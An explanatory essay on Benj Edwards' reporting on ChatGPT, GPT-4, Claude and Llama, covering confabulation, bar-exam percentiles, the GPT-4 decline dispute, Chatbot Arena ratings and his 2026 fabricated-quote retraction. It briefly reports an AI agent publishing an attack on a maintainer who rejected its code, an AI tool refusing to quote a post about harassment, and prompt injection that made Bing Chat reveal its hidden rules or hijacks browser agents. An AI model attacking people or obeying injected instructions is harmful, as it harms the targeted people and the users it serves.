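# Benj Edwards' reporting on major language model releases, from ChatGPT onward

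## Edwards' AI beat and the arrival of ChatGPT

Benj Edwards, a journalist and technology historian, covered artificial intelligence for Ars Technica, Condé Nast's technology news site, from 2022 until February 2026. He founded the site's AI beat the year image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 reached a wide public, and he was covering the field when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He later reported on rival systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

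His earlier subject was mostly old machines. He has collected vintage computers and video games for more than thirty years, has run the blog Vintage Computing and Gaming since 2005, and has interviewed people such as Steve Wozniak of Apple and Nolan Bushnell of Atari. In 2020 he wrote about the danger that AI-generated fakes pose to the historical record. Once he was on the AI beat, the question of what to call things kept coming up, and in December 2023 Tara Coughlin interviewed him on exactly that in Looks Like New's *What is the new language of AI?*

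The account below relies on quotations from his articles and on other writers' descriptions of them, not on the full Ars archive. Much of it comes from the blog of Simon Willison, an independent researcher and the creator of the data tool Datasette, who tagged 17 posts with Edwards' name between February 2023 and August 2025. These posts are a friendly sample, since Edwards often quoted Willison, and Willison wrote many of them because he had been quoted.

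### Models, benchmarks and releases

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, by the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), describes the steps. Software first turns text into numerical units called tokens, roughly words or pieces of words. The model then weighs how much each token matters to the others around it, and ranks the possible next tokens by how likely they are, given the text so far. It adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. The model can choose at random among the few most likely tokens, which makes the prose more varied.

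Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that produce these estimates. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. ChatGPT ran on a revised version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback so that its answers would be more useful and less often offensive or wrong. OpenAI can change the ChatGPT product and the model it runs on separately.

A developer releases a new model by letting outsiders use it through a chat page, a programming interface or a download. The announcement usually includes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A reporter writing that day has the company's description, its reported scores and whatever they find in a few hours of use.

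### Why ChatGPT makes things up

In early April 2023, as people were complaining that ChatGPT had defamed them, Edwards published a long explanatory article, *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up*. (Bing Chat was Microsoft's chatbot.) He interviewed several experts about possible remedies, and Willison helped review the text.

The article's central example is a nursery rhyme. Edwards wrote that GPT-3 usually continues "Mary had a" with "little lamb", probably because its training data contains thousands of copies of the line. Adding "In the hospital" to the start of the prompt changes the continuation to something like "baby" or "series of tests". The model computes its probabilities from the whole sequence, not just the last three words, so the added phrase makes "little" less likely and "baby" more likely.

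The model could produce "little lamb" by recalling a much-repeated string. The hospital version is harder to explain that way, because the model has to combine a setting with a sentence pattern. That ability makes a chatbot useful on questions nobody has asked before. In both cases, the program calculates which continuation is likely, without checking whether Mary exists. A likely continuation is often true, since people write many true sentences.

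Edwards called ChatGPT a "prediction machine" that makes errors by "filling in the blanks with plausible-sounding words" when its data lacks the information it needs. Willison's favourite example was that a chatbot could invent the contents of a web page from its address alone. The words in the address can give it enough context to write a convincing summary, just as "hospital" gives it enough context to predict "baby".

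This account of the mechanism was sound but simplified. The rhyme describes raw GPT-3 and leaves out the later training on human feedback, which also shapes what ChatGPT asserts. Pantsar and Fabry dislike Edwards' vocabulary but describe the cause in much the same way. In their view, factual mistakes are not ordinary bugs, and they are bound to occur where a fact fits badly with the general patterns the model has learned.

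### The argument over "confabulation"

The usual word for such errors was and still is "hallucination", but Edwards preferred "confabulation". He explained that in human psychology, a person confabulates when the brain fills a gap in memory convincingly, with no intention to deceive. He called the word "similarly imperfect" and granted that ChatGPT does not work like a human brain, but thought it the better metaphor because it captured "a creative gap-filling principle". He also objected that "hallucination" makes the model sound like a person and lets developers blame it for output they should answer for themselves.

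Some clinicians agreed. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, a report on letters in the journal JAMA Internal Medicine, quotes the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton, who called "confabulation" the more appropriate term and the one consistent with clinical usage. A post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), gives the plainest explanation. A hallucination is a fault of perception, and a chatbot that invents a reference has not misperceived the user's prompt. Confabulation is associated with memory disorders, so the term is at least a closer fit for a system that answers from stored word patterns instead of facts.

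Pantsar and Fabry still reject "confabulation", using Edwards' passage as their main example. They judge a metaphor by whether it uses something readers understand well to explain something they understand less well. They argue that the word fails this test, partly because specialists disagree on what it means. Its definitions are variously memory-based, linguistic and epistemic, and the behaviour occurs in dementia patients, young children and healthy adults in decision experiments. Edwards avoids this problem by choosing the memory-based definition. But under that definition, a person seems to remember an episode from their own past, and a chatbot has no past episodes to misremember. On the current view, people also confabulate to make sense of their own lives to themselves and others, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

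This seems too strict a standard for a metaphor. Pantsar and Fabry allow that the two sides may match only partly, and Edwards claimed only one similarity. An objection that is harder to answer is that "gap-filling" suggests something special happens each time the model gives a false answer, when it produces true and false sentences in the same way, by predicting tokens. For this reason, other philosophers have called the output "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Pantsar and Fabry reject that label too.

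Later research fits Edwards' 2023 explanation fairly well. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the internal workings of Claude, the company's language model, and found circuits that make it decline to answer by default. When the model has enough information, other activity suppresses those circuits and it answers. It invented answers when this suppression happened by mistake, for example when it recognised a name but had little information to go with it. This resembles filling a gap when the model should have stopped, though Edwards' explanation was less specific.

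Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, published on 7 April 2023, recommended Edwards' article as an excellent treatment of the problem but argued, on practical grounds, that the search for the right term was a distraction. Willison pointed out that even "confabulates" implies a mind, and that it takes a paragraph to explain. He thought new users needed a warning they would understand at once, and he chose "ChatGPT will lie to you" even though it implies an intention that the software lacks. Newcomers who hear that warning know to be careful but not when, whereas those who have had "confabulation" explained to them know to check obscure names, exact citations and unread documents.

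Edwards credits himself with popularising the term in this use. Pantsar and Fabry count it among the three most common metaphors for chatbot errors, but found it less common than "hallucination". Edwards' own language kept changing, and in August 2025 he described language models as "intelligence without agency", a voice that comes from no one. That description is slightly at odds with a term for something people do.

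### Reporting on ChatGPT after the launch

Much of Edwards' later coverage of ChatGPT dealt with what happened when people relied on it. In August 2023 he reported on an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting sex acts. Staff asked ChatGPT whether each book contained such a scene. Edwards asked Willison for comment, and Willison applied the April argument to the district's decision. He said that OpenAI did not disclose its training data, so nobody could know whether the model had seen the full text of a given book, and if it had not, it had no basis for a useful answer.

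A month earlier, Edwards had written *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*. Willison was one of the doubters. He suspected that the novelty had worn off and users were noticing flaws that had been there all along. But his comment to Edwards was about OpenAI's lack of release notes, which left developers building on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways. This was the more durable point because it held whether or not the study was right.

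Edwards wrote a retrospective for ChatGPT's first anniversary, on 30 November 2023. Willison reproduced his own contribution to it in a post of the same title, *ChatGPT is one year old. Here's how it changed the world*. Willison, who had spent April telling people that ChatGPT would lie to them, was cautiously hopeful. He asked readers to imagine everyone being able to automate tedious information work without a computer science degree, and said he was "seeing glimpses" that language models might help towards that.

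Edwards' opinion of what the tools were good for followed from his account of their errors. In July 2024 he wrote that language models are "strongest as translators of information that you provide", and advised people to bring their own data, which is a sensible precaution if models make things up when they lack information. He expected people to make the breakthroughs, with the models helping to carry ideas from one field to another.

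In December 2024 Edwards returned to the defamation problem, reporting that ChatGPT halted with an error when it was about to produce certain names, among them David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had been the victim in one of the best-known cases, in March 2023. OpenAI's programming interface produced the names without trouble, so the block was in the consumer product and not in the model. Twenty months after Edwards' article on why chatbots invent things, OpenAI was apparently handling these complaints by filtering the names.

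Willison appears in many of these pieces. He was a sensible source because he uses the models daily, builds software with them and has no employer's model to defend. But he is one person with settled opinions, so Ars readers who saw him quoted repeatedly learned more about how the tools behave than about the range of views on them.

### The retraction and dismissal of February 2026

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published an article by Edwards and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, about an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act online by itself. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an agent, and the account had then published an attack on him. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece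 on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that Ars had never contacted him and that the words were not his.

The article was online for less than two hours, from 2:40 pm to 4:22 pm Eastern time, according to the retraction notice reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026).

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open his site, which blocks AI scrapers, and had made up the quotations. That would have been confabulation in the April 2023 sense. Edwards gave a different explanation in a Bluesky statement, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* quotes at length. He said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages from the blog post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, and did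 not check it against the original. By this account, ChatGPT had the source text, so supplying one's own data did not prevent the error. Edwards, who called the error a "hallucination", took full responsibility, apologised to Shambaugh and said that Orland had no part in it.

Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, apologised on 15 February. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes his statement that "We have reviewed recent work and have not identified additional issues". Fisher said the incident appeared to be isolated. "Recent work" is vague, so his statement is weak evidence either way about articles from 2022 or 2023.

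Ars dismissed Edwards at the end of the month. Maggie Harrison Dupré confirmed the dismissal for the news site Futurism in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars and Condé Nast did not reply to her questions, and Edwards told her he could not comment. By 28 February, his Ars biography was in the past tense.

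## GPT-4, Bard and Gemini: company claims at launch

Many people first used GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to the model behind ChatGPT, without knowing it. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023, but did not confirm which model the chatbot ran on until OpenAI launched GPT-4 five weeks later. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, telling users of the preview that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model".

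### Bing Chat

Edwards covered Bing Chat from the first day. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists three of Edwards' articles from that week. The first reported the announcement. The second, on 10 February, was about prompt injection, in which text given to a language model overrides its developer's instructions. The attack made Bing Chat print the hidden rules Microsoft had written for it. A user then reported that the chatbot reacted badly when shown Ars Technica's article about the attack. Ars Technica tested this itself, got the same behaviour, and published the third article, *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, on 14 February. Readers could not have learned about the hidden rules or this behaviour from Microsoft's announcement.

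Two days later, Edwards posted two objections on Twitter. He called it "deeply unethical" for a company of Microsoft's size to lend its authority to "a superhuman liar", or to suggest that people could rely on the chatbot for facts. He also thought it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had human feelings. The posts are no longer on Twitter, but Willison had copied them to his blog.

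The first objection has held up well. ChatGPT made things up too, but Microsoft was putting the same kind of output into a search engine, where people go to look up facts. Microsoft's own demonstration contained errors, some of them in summaries of financial reports. Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that the search engine might be "one of the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far.

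Ars' headlines, which Edwards may not have written, seem inconsistent with the second objection. The phrases "spills its secrets" and "loses its mind" make a program sound much like a person, as does "liar". By April, Edwards was instead using "confabulation", which involves no intention to deceive.

Edwards and Willison discussed the episode again in a live conversation on 19 November 2024, titled *Our First Encounter with Manipulative AI*. The title applies "manipulative" to the AI, whereas in February 2023 Edwards had used the word for how the chatbot came across to the public, which was Microsoft's responsibility. They also discussed a post from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, in which a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a preview of the chatbot was misbehaving. Microsoft therefore had a public warning more than two months before it launched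 the chatbot. Ten days after the launch, it limited conversations to five turns, explaining that long sessions could confuse the model.

### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March 2023. The launch post, *GPT-4*, described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but said it showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". Its main example was a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%.

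Edwards' headline that day was *OpenAI's GPT-4 exhibits "human-level performance" on professional benchmarks*. It limited the claim to tests, but only the quotation marks showed that the claim was OpenAI's. It also kept the flattering half of OpenAI's sentence and dropped the half about real-world scenarios. It was still more careful than a Forbes headline from the same day, *GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar*, which stated OpenAI's estimate as fact (cited in Martínez, 2024, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*). Fortune led with the weaknesses. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, attributed the exam scores to the company and went straight on to the model's limitations.

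The full results were much more uneven than "human-level" suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places the model at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, but at about the 54th on the writing part, the same as GPT-3.5. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement English Literature, a school exam, and below the 5th on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. "Human-level" could describe nearly all of these scores, since some humans get them.

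OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-4's faults, warning that it still invented facts, made reasoning errors and could be confidently wrong. But it sometimes presented its improvements in the most favourable way. In its launch post, OpenAI said GPT-4 scored "40% higher" than GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy, while in its technical report it gave the gain as 19 percentage points. Both can be true if GPT-3.5 scored about 47% and GPT-4 about 66%. GPT-4 would then still have failed about a third of the time on questions designed to provoke errors.

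### The bar exam percentile

Researchers from the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the simulated Uniform Bar Exam for OpenAI. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, above the 270 that most participating states require.

A percentile also depends on the group the score is compared with, and OpenAI did not say which group it used. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. OpenAI listed sources for its other exam percentiles, but Martínez found nothing about the bar exam in them. The nearest thing to an explanation was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the test. The footnote referred to a chart "generally available online" and put GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile.

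The best-known charts of that kind come from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar exam until 2019. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. The median in the charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the latest available July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

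July candidates include repeat takers, so Martínez made a separate estimate for first-time takers. Their official average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Examiners scale the essays to match that half, so Martínez doubled the figure to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. Martínez then assumed that scores follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate. The formula is σ = (x − μ) / z, where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the average, and z how many standard deviations the pass mark must be from the average to produce that pass rate.

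On this curve, about 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4, and about 31% fail by scoring below 270. So 69 of every 100 takers pass, and 31 of those 69 score below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 45th percentile of people who pass. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but the results section gives the 45th, which matches this calculation.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
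|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

The essay scores are the least certain, because the researchers who graded them did not report using an official marking guide or having any training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, but the scores those samples received are unknown. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% compared with the original 75.7%.

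The original test's researchers rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez's figures are also estimates, affected by the normal curve and the New York data. But Martínez has the stronger argument about the comparison group, because a claim about how GPT-4 compares with lawyers should not rest on a sitting full of people who have just failed. GPT-4 almost certainly passed, since the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to eliminate its 28-point margin. The improvement over GPT-3.5, which Martínez puts at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, was still enormous. The re-evaluation therefore overturns the "top 10%" claim but not the claim of "human-level performance".

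### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its launch. OpenAI denied making it worse. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to confirm the decline. The researchers sent the same questions to the March and June versions of the model through OpenAI's API. In the figures that first attracted attention, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* largely accepted the result.

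Edwards' headline, *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, gave both sides, and the doubters had a good case. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the study's test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's guess had changed, but that it had been no good at the task in either month.

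They also objected to the coding test. Chen and colleagues had counted an answer as a success only if it ran exactly as the model produced it. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. These marks help a chat window display the code but stop it from running, and nobody had checked whether the code inside them was right.

Both objections depended on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from its initial training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat. Developers frequently fine-tune the model afterwards, which costs little and changes how it responds to a given prompt. The model can therefore still have an ability when the old prompt no longer brings it out.

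Chen and colleagues answered much of this in a revised version that October. They added 500 composite numbers and now found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. The share of its code answers that ran as produced fell from 52% to 10%, but the share that passed after the researchers removed the extra text rose from 52% to 70%. On these 50 easy problems, GPT-4 had become better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to write only code.

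The new figures on primes give the critics less support. In March GPT-4 got about 70% of the composite numbers right, along with nearly all the primes, so it was doing more than guessing "prime" every time. The two groups had tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, most of which have a small factor that makes them easy to identify. The groups also disagreed about a transcript in which the March version, testing 19,997, listed the primes it needed to try and then stated that none of them divided it. Chen and colleagues counted this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model had produced the answer without doing the divisions.

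Part of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. The researchers had asked it to think step by step, and in March this raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Other results improved. GPT-4 gave direct answers to fewer questions it should have refused, and it did far better on questions that required combining several facts.

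The sceptics in Edwards' headline were right to doubt that the model had lost capability, but its behaviour had changed substantially. Willison suspected that users were simply noticing old flaws. That could explain some of the complaints, but not a coding tool that stopped working because the model had begun to add formatting marks. The headline also tied the study to "capability", a reading Narayanan and Kapoor thought mistaken. "Study finds ChatGPT's behaviour is changing" would have been closer to the evidence.

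OpenAI announced in its launch post that it would update GPT-4 automatically and that developers could keep the March version only until 14 June. It removed GPT-4 from its programming interface altogether in October 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun any of these tests.

### Bard, Gemini and the limits of attribution

Edwards also covered Google's chatbot, Bard, and its later Gemini models, but few outside sources describe what he wrote about them. None of the 17 posts that Willison tagged with Edwards' name is about either. Ars published a comparison of ChatGPT and Bard in April 2023, but without an independent account of who ran which tests, it doesn't show how Edwards himself judged the two.

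Gemini would have been a good test of his approach, because Google compared its largest version, Gemini Ultra, with GPT-4. Such comparisons depend heavily on how each company prompts its model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt. A rival's score is comparable only if its developer used much the same method. Martínez found that GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice bar questions correctly with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a carefully written one that included sample answers, a gap large enough to reverse many rankings. An edited demonstration video, such as the one Google made for Gemini, is even harder to assess, because viewers cannot tell how long the model took or what prompts it received.

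Attributing a claim to the company tells readers who is vouching for it, and the report stays accurate even if the claim turns out to be wrong. Edwards' GPT-4 headline needed no correction when Martínez lowered the percentile, whereas the Forbes headline now looks wrong. But quoting a claim doesn't help readers decide whether to believe it. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three problems that make language models hard to evaluate, and all of them apply to the bar exam. The result may depend on the prompt. The test may not measure what people think it measures, and answering multiple-choice questions is not much like a lawyer's daily work. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

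On launch day, a reporter with a few hours could have made some progress on the first two by reading the technical report closely. It gave no source for the bar exam percentile, and it showed poor results on essay-based exams. Journalists could not look for contamination that OpenAI had missed, because the company kept its training data secret. OpenAI did disclose that some exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data, and it reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions. It also found that parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally got into the training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

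## Claude and Llama: benchmarks, user votes and the meaning of "open"

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the largest. The company said that Opus showed "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks" and published a table showing that Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the common benchmarks. ETCentric's *Anthropic’s Claude 3 AI Is Said to Have ‘Near-Human’ Abilities* quotes Ars Technica's launch report at length, crediting the site but not naming Edwards. The Ars Technica report said that Opus beat GPT-4 on ten benchmarks "according to Anthropic", attributing the scores to the company much as Edwards had done with GPT-4 a year earlier.

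It also judged that earlier Claude models had been slightly behind OpenAI's best, and that Anthropic had now "perhaps finally caught up with OpenAI's released models". The "perhaps" was sensible, because most of Anthropic's table compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and OpenAI had since released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had optimised prompts for the tests and reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo.

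The headlines on Edwards' other Claude stories are less consistent in attributing claims. In May 2023 he covered Anthropic's written principles for training Claude under the headline *AI gains "values" with Anthropic's new Constitutional AI chatbot approach*, with the doubtful word in quotation marks. Two years later, his Claude 4 story was headlined *New Claude 4 AI model refactored code for 7 hours straight*, with no source for the seven hours. The article's web address is more cautious, "anthropic calls new claude 4 worlds best ai coding model", and perhaps comes from an earlier headline. In August 2025, when Anthropic released a browser extension that let Claude click through web pages by itself, the headline led with the risk of hijacking. Hidden instructions on a website could take control of the program, a version of the prompt injection he had reported on with Bing Chat.

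### How Arena votes become ratings

On 27 March 2024, three weeks after the Claude 3 launch, Edwards reported that Claude 3 had surpassed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, in an article whose headline began "The king is dead". Chatbot Arena, then run by a research group called LMSYS, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

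LMSYS first turned the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, who improve and decline, but most language models stay the same after release. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains the switch to a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the whole history of votes at once and ignores their order. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. Ratings on this scale predict how often one model will beat another:

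P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% predicted chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model about 91%. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, because only the difference matters. A rating therefore measures voters' preference for a model over the others, not whether the model is good.

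Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* printed that week's leaderboard. The last column below shows the formula's results for those ratings.

| Model | Rank | Rating | Votes | Opus's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 1253 | 33,250 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1 | 1251 | 54,141 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 1 | 1248 | 34,825 | 50.7% |
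| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6 | 1185 | 33,499 | 59.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 8 | 1158 | 51,860 | 63.3% |

With a 2-point lead, Opus should win about 503 of every 1,000 votes against the November version of GPT-4 Turbo. It would take about 116,000 votes between the two models to distinguish a margin that small from chance, and Opus had only 33,250 votes against all opponents combined.

Tom's Guide left out the margins of error, but the shared first place gives a good idea of them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model drops a place only when another model's whole range of plausible ratings is above its own, so the three models in joint first place had overlapping ranges. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists a much later model, from October 2026, with a margin of about 6.5 points either way on 10,470 votes. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number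 of votes, Opus's would have been roughly 4 points and its nearest rival's roughly 3.

"Surpasses" was therefore too strong, and "draws level with" would have been accurate. Other outlets went further than Ars. Tom's Guide reported that Claude had knocked GPT-4 into second place, although the table directly below ranked them equal. An updated GPT-4 was back on top by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024), although Opus still led on prompts of more than 500 tokens.

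Edwards' broader argument did not depend on those 2 points. In *The king is dead*, Willison (2024) reproduces the comment he gave Edwards, which ended by noting that GPT-4 was over a year old and that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". The table supports this, since voters clearly preferred Opus to the original GPT-4 and rated it almost the same as the newest version. That also fits the launch report's "perhaps finally caught up".

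### The case for vibemarking

By July 2024 Edwards had come to prefer sites like Chatbot Arena to the usual benchmarks. In a passage that Willison quoted on 23 July, he wrote that the benchmarks "aren't necessarily scientifically sound" and don't convey what it is like to use a model. He called measuring that experience through such sites "vibemarking" and thought it was "a better way to judge new LLMs".

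The bar exam dispute had already shown how benchmarks could go wrong. Chiang and colleagues give further reasons to prefer live votes. Fixed tests rarely contain open-ended questions, their answers leak into training data over time, and many useful tasks have no single right answer. Arena visitors bring new questions every day, and they vote before they see the models' names, so they cannot favour a brand they like. Chiang and colleagues also report that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

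User votes provided evidence in the 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 had declined. LMSYS, whose users voted without knowing which version they were reading, separated the votes for the March and June versions and found March ahead by 49 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of votes. It first suspected that its users had changed, or that the March version had benefited because it had not been compared with newer models. It put that version back on the site, where it kept its position in the first 1,000 new votes. The March version was still 27 points ahead in the March 2024 table.

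Voters' standards were also rising, much as Willison had suspected at the time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For the fourteen pairs compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The same people became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

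This is good evidence for one part of Edwards' position. A reviewer who tries one model in March and another in September is comparing the second with their memory of the first, and their standard has probably changed in between. Side-by-side votes avoid that problem.

Arena votes are a poor measure of "the subjective experience" of using a model. In the Arena data that Chiang and colleagues describe, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer was 269 tokens, or about 200 words. Most votes therefore reflect a first impression of one short answer. Few Arena visitors use a model long enough to learn whether it loses track of instructions or invents citations, as someone who worked with it for a week would.

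### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can also train models to do well in a ranking of first impressions. In March 2025, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warned that some models might have become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena. Meta released Llama 4 the following month, and a dispute began over the version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had entered in the Arena.

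Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, says that Meta tuned this version to dominate the leaderboard. When asked the time, the model responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer. Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for an answer that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable, and the 52% figure is hard to interpret because two judges choosing between equally good answers would disagree about half the time. The *Wizard of Oz* vote is better evidence of a problem, since visitors who don't check a made-up answer may well vote for it.

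Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. A developer could do this, publish only the best-scoring variant and withdraw the rest. The Arena did not guarantee that the public could use the version on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues cite the Maverick case on this point. This is the worst of the problems for a reader choosing a model, because the rating may belong to a version they can't get.

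Picking the best of many scores also inflates the result, even if every variant is equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the highest of 27 will usually be about two standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes per variant, that is roughly 12 points.

The organisers, writing as Arena, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would fade as people cast new votes after release. They objected to a chart suggesting gains of more than 100 points, because it came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. That objection seems right, but even 11 points is a lot when the gaps between models are small. In March 2024, 5 points separated first place from third, and a 2-point lead produced headlines in several outlets.

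Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's systems had room for, and that it had published its policy on 1 March 2024. It pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, the AI company where many of the researchers worked. Singh and colleagues had disclosed that Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and said the company had launched its private variants as part of the study. Arena weakened its defence of the policy by promising in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version had not made this clear.

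Another disagreement was about training on Arena data, of which Google and OpenAI received much more than smaller developers did. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, not by human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how many Arena points a developer could gain, but it does show that training on Arena-style questions improves results on other Arena-style questions, which is the usual complaint about benchmarks.

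Arena agreed to mark retired models. It also agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit of perhaps three variants and to publish every score. Arena kept its rule of publishing results only for models the public can use.

User votes still have some value, and these problems may have affected the ratings from early 2024 less. But Edwards had recommended the Arena as an alternative to unsound benchmarks, and by 2025 it had become another benchmark with contamination and selective reporting.

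### Graded work

Edwards' criticism of benchmarks has held up better than his remedy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

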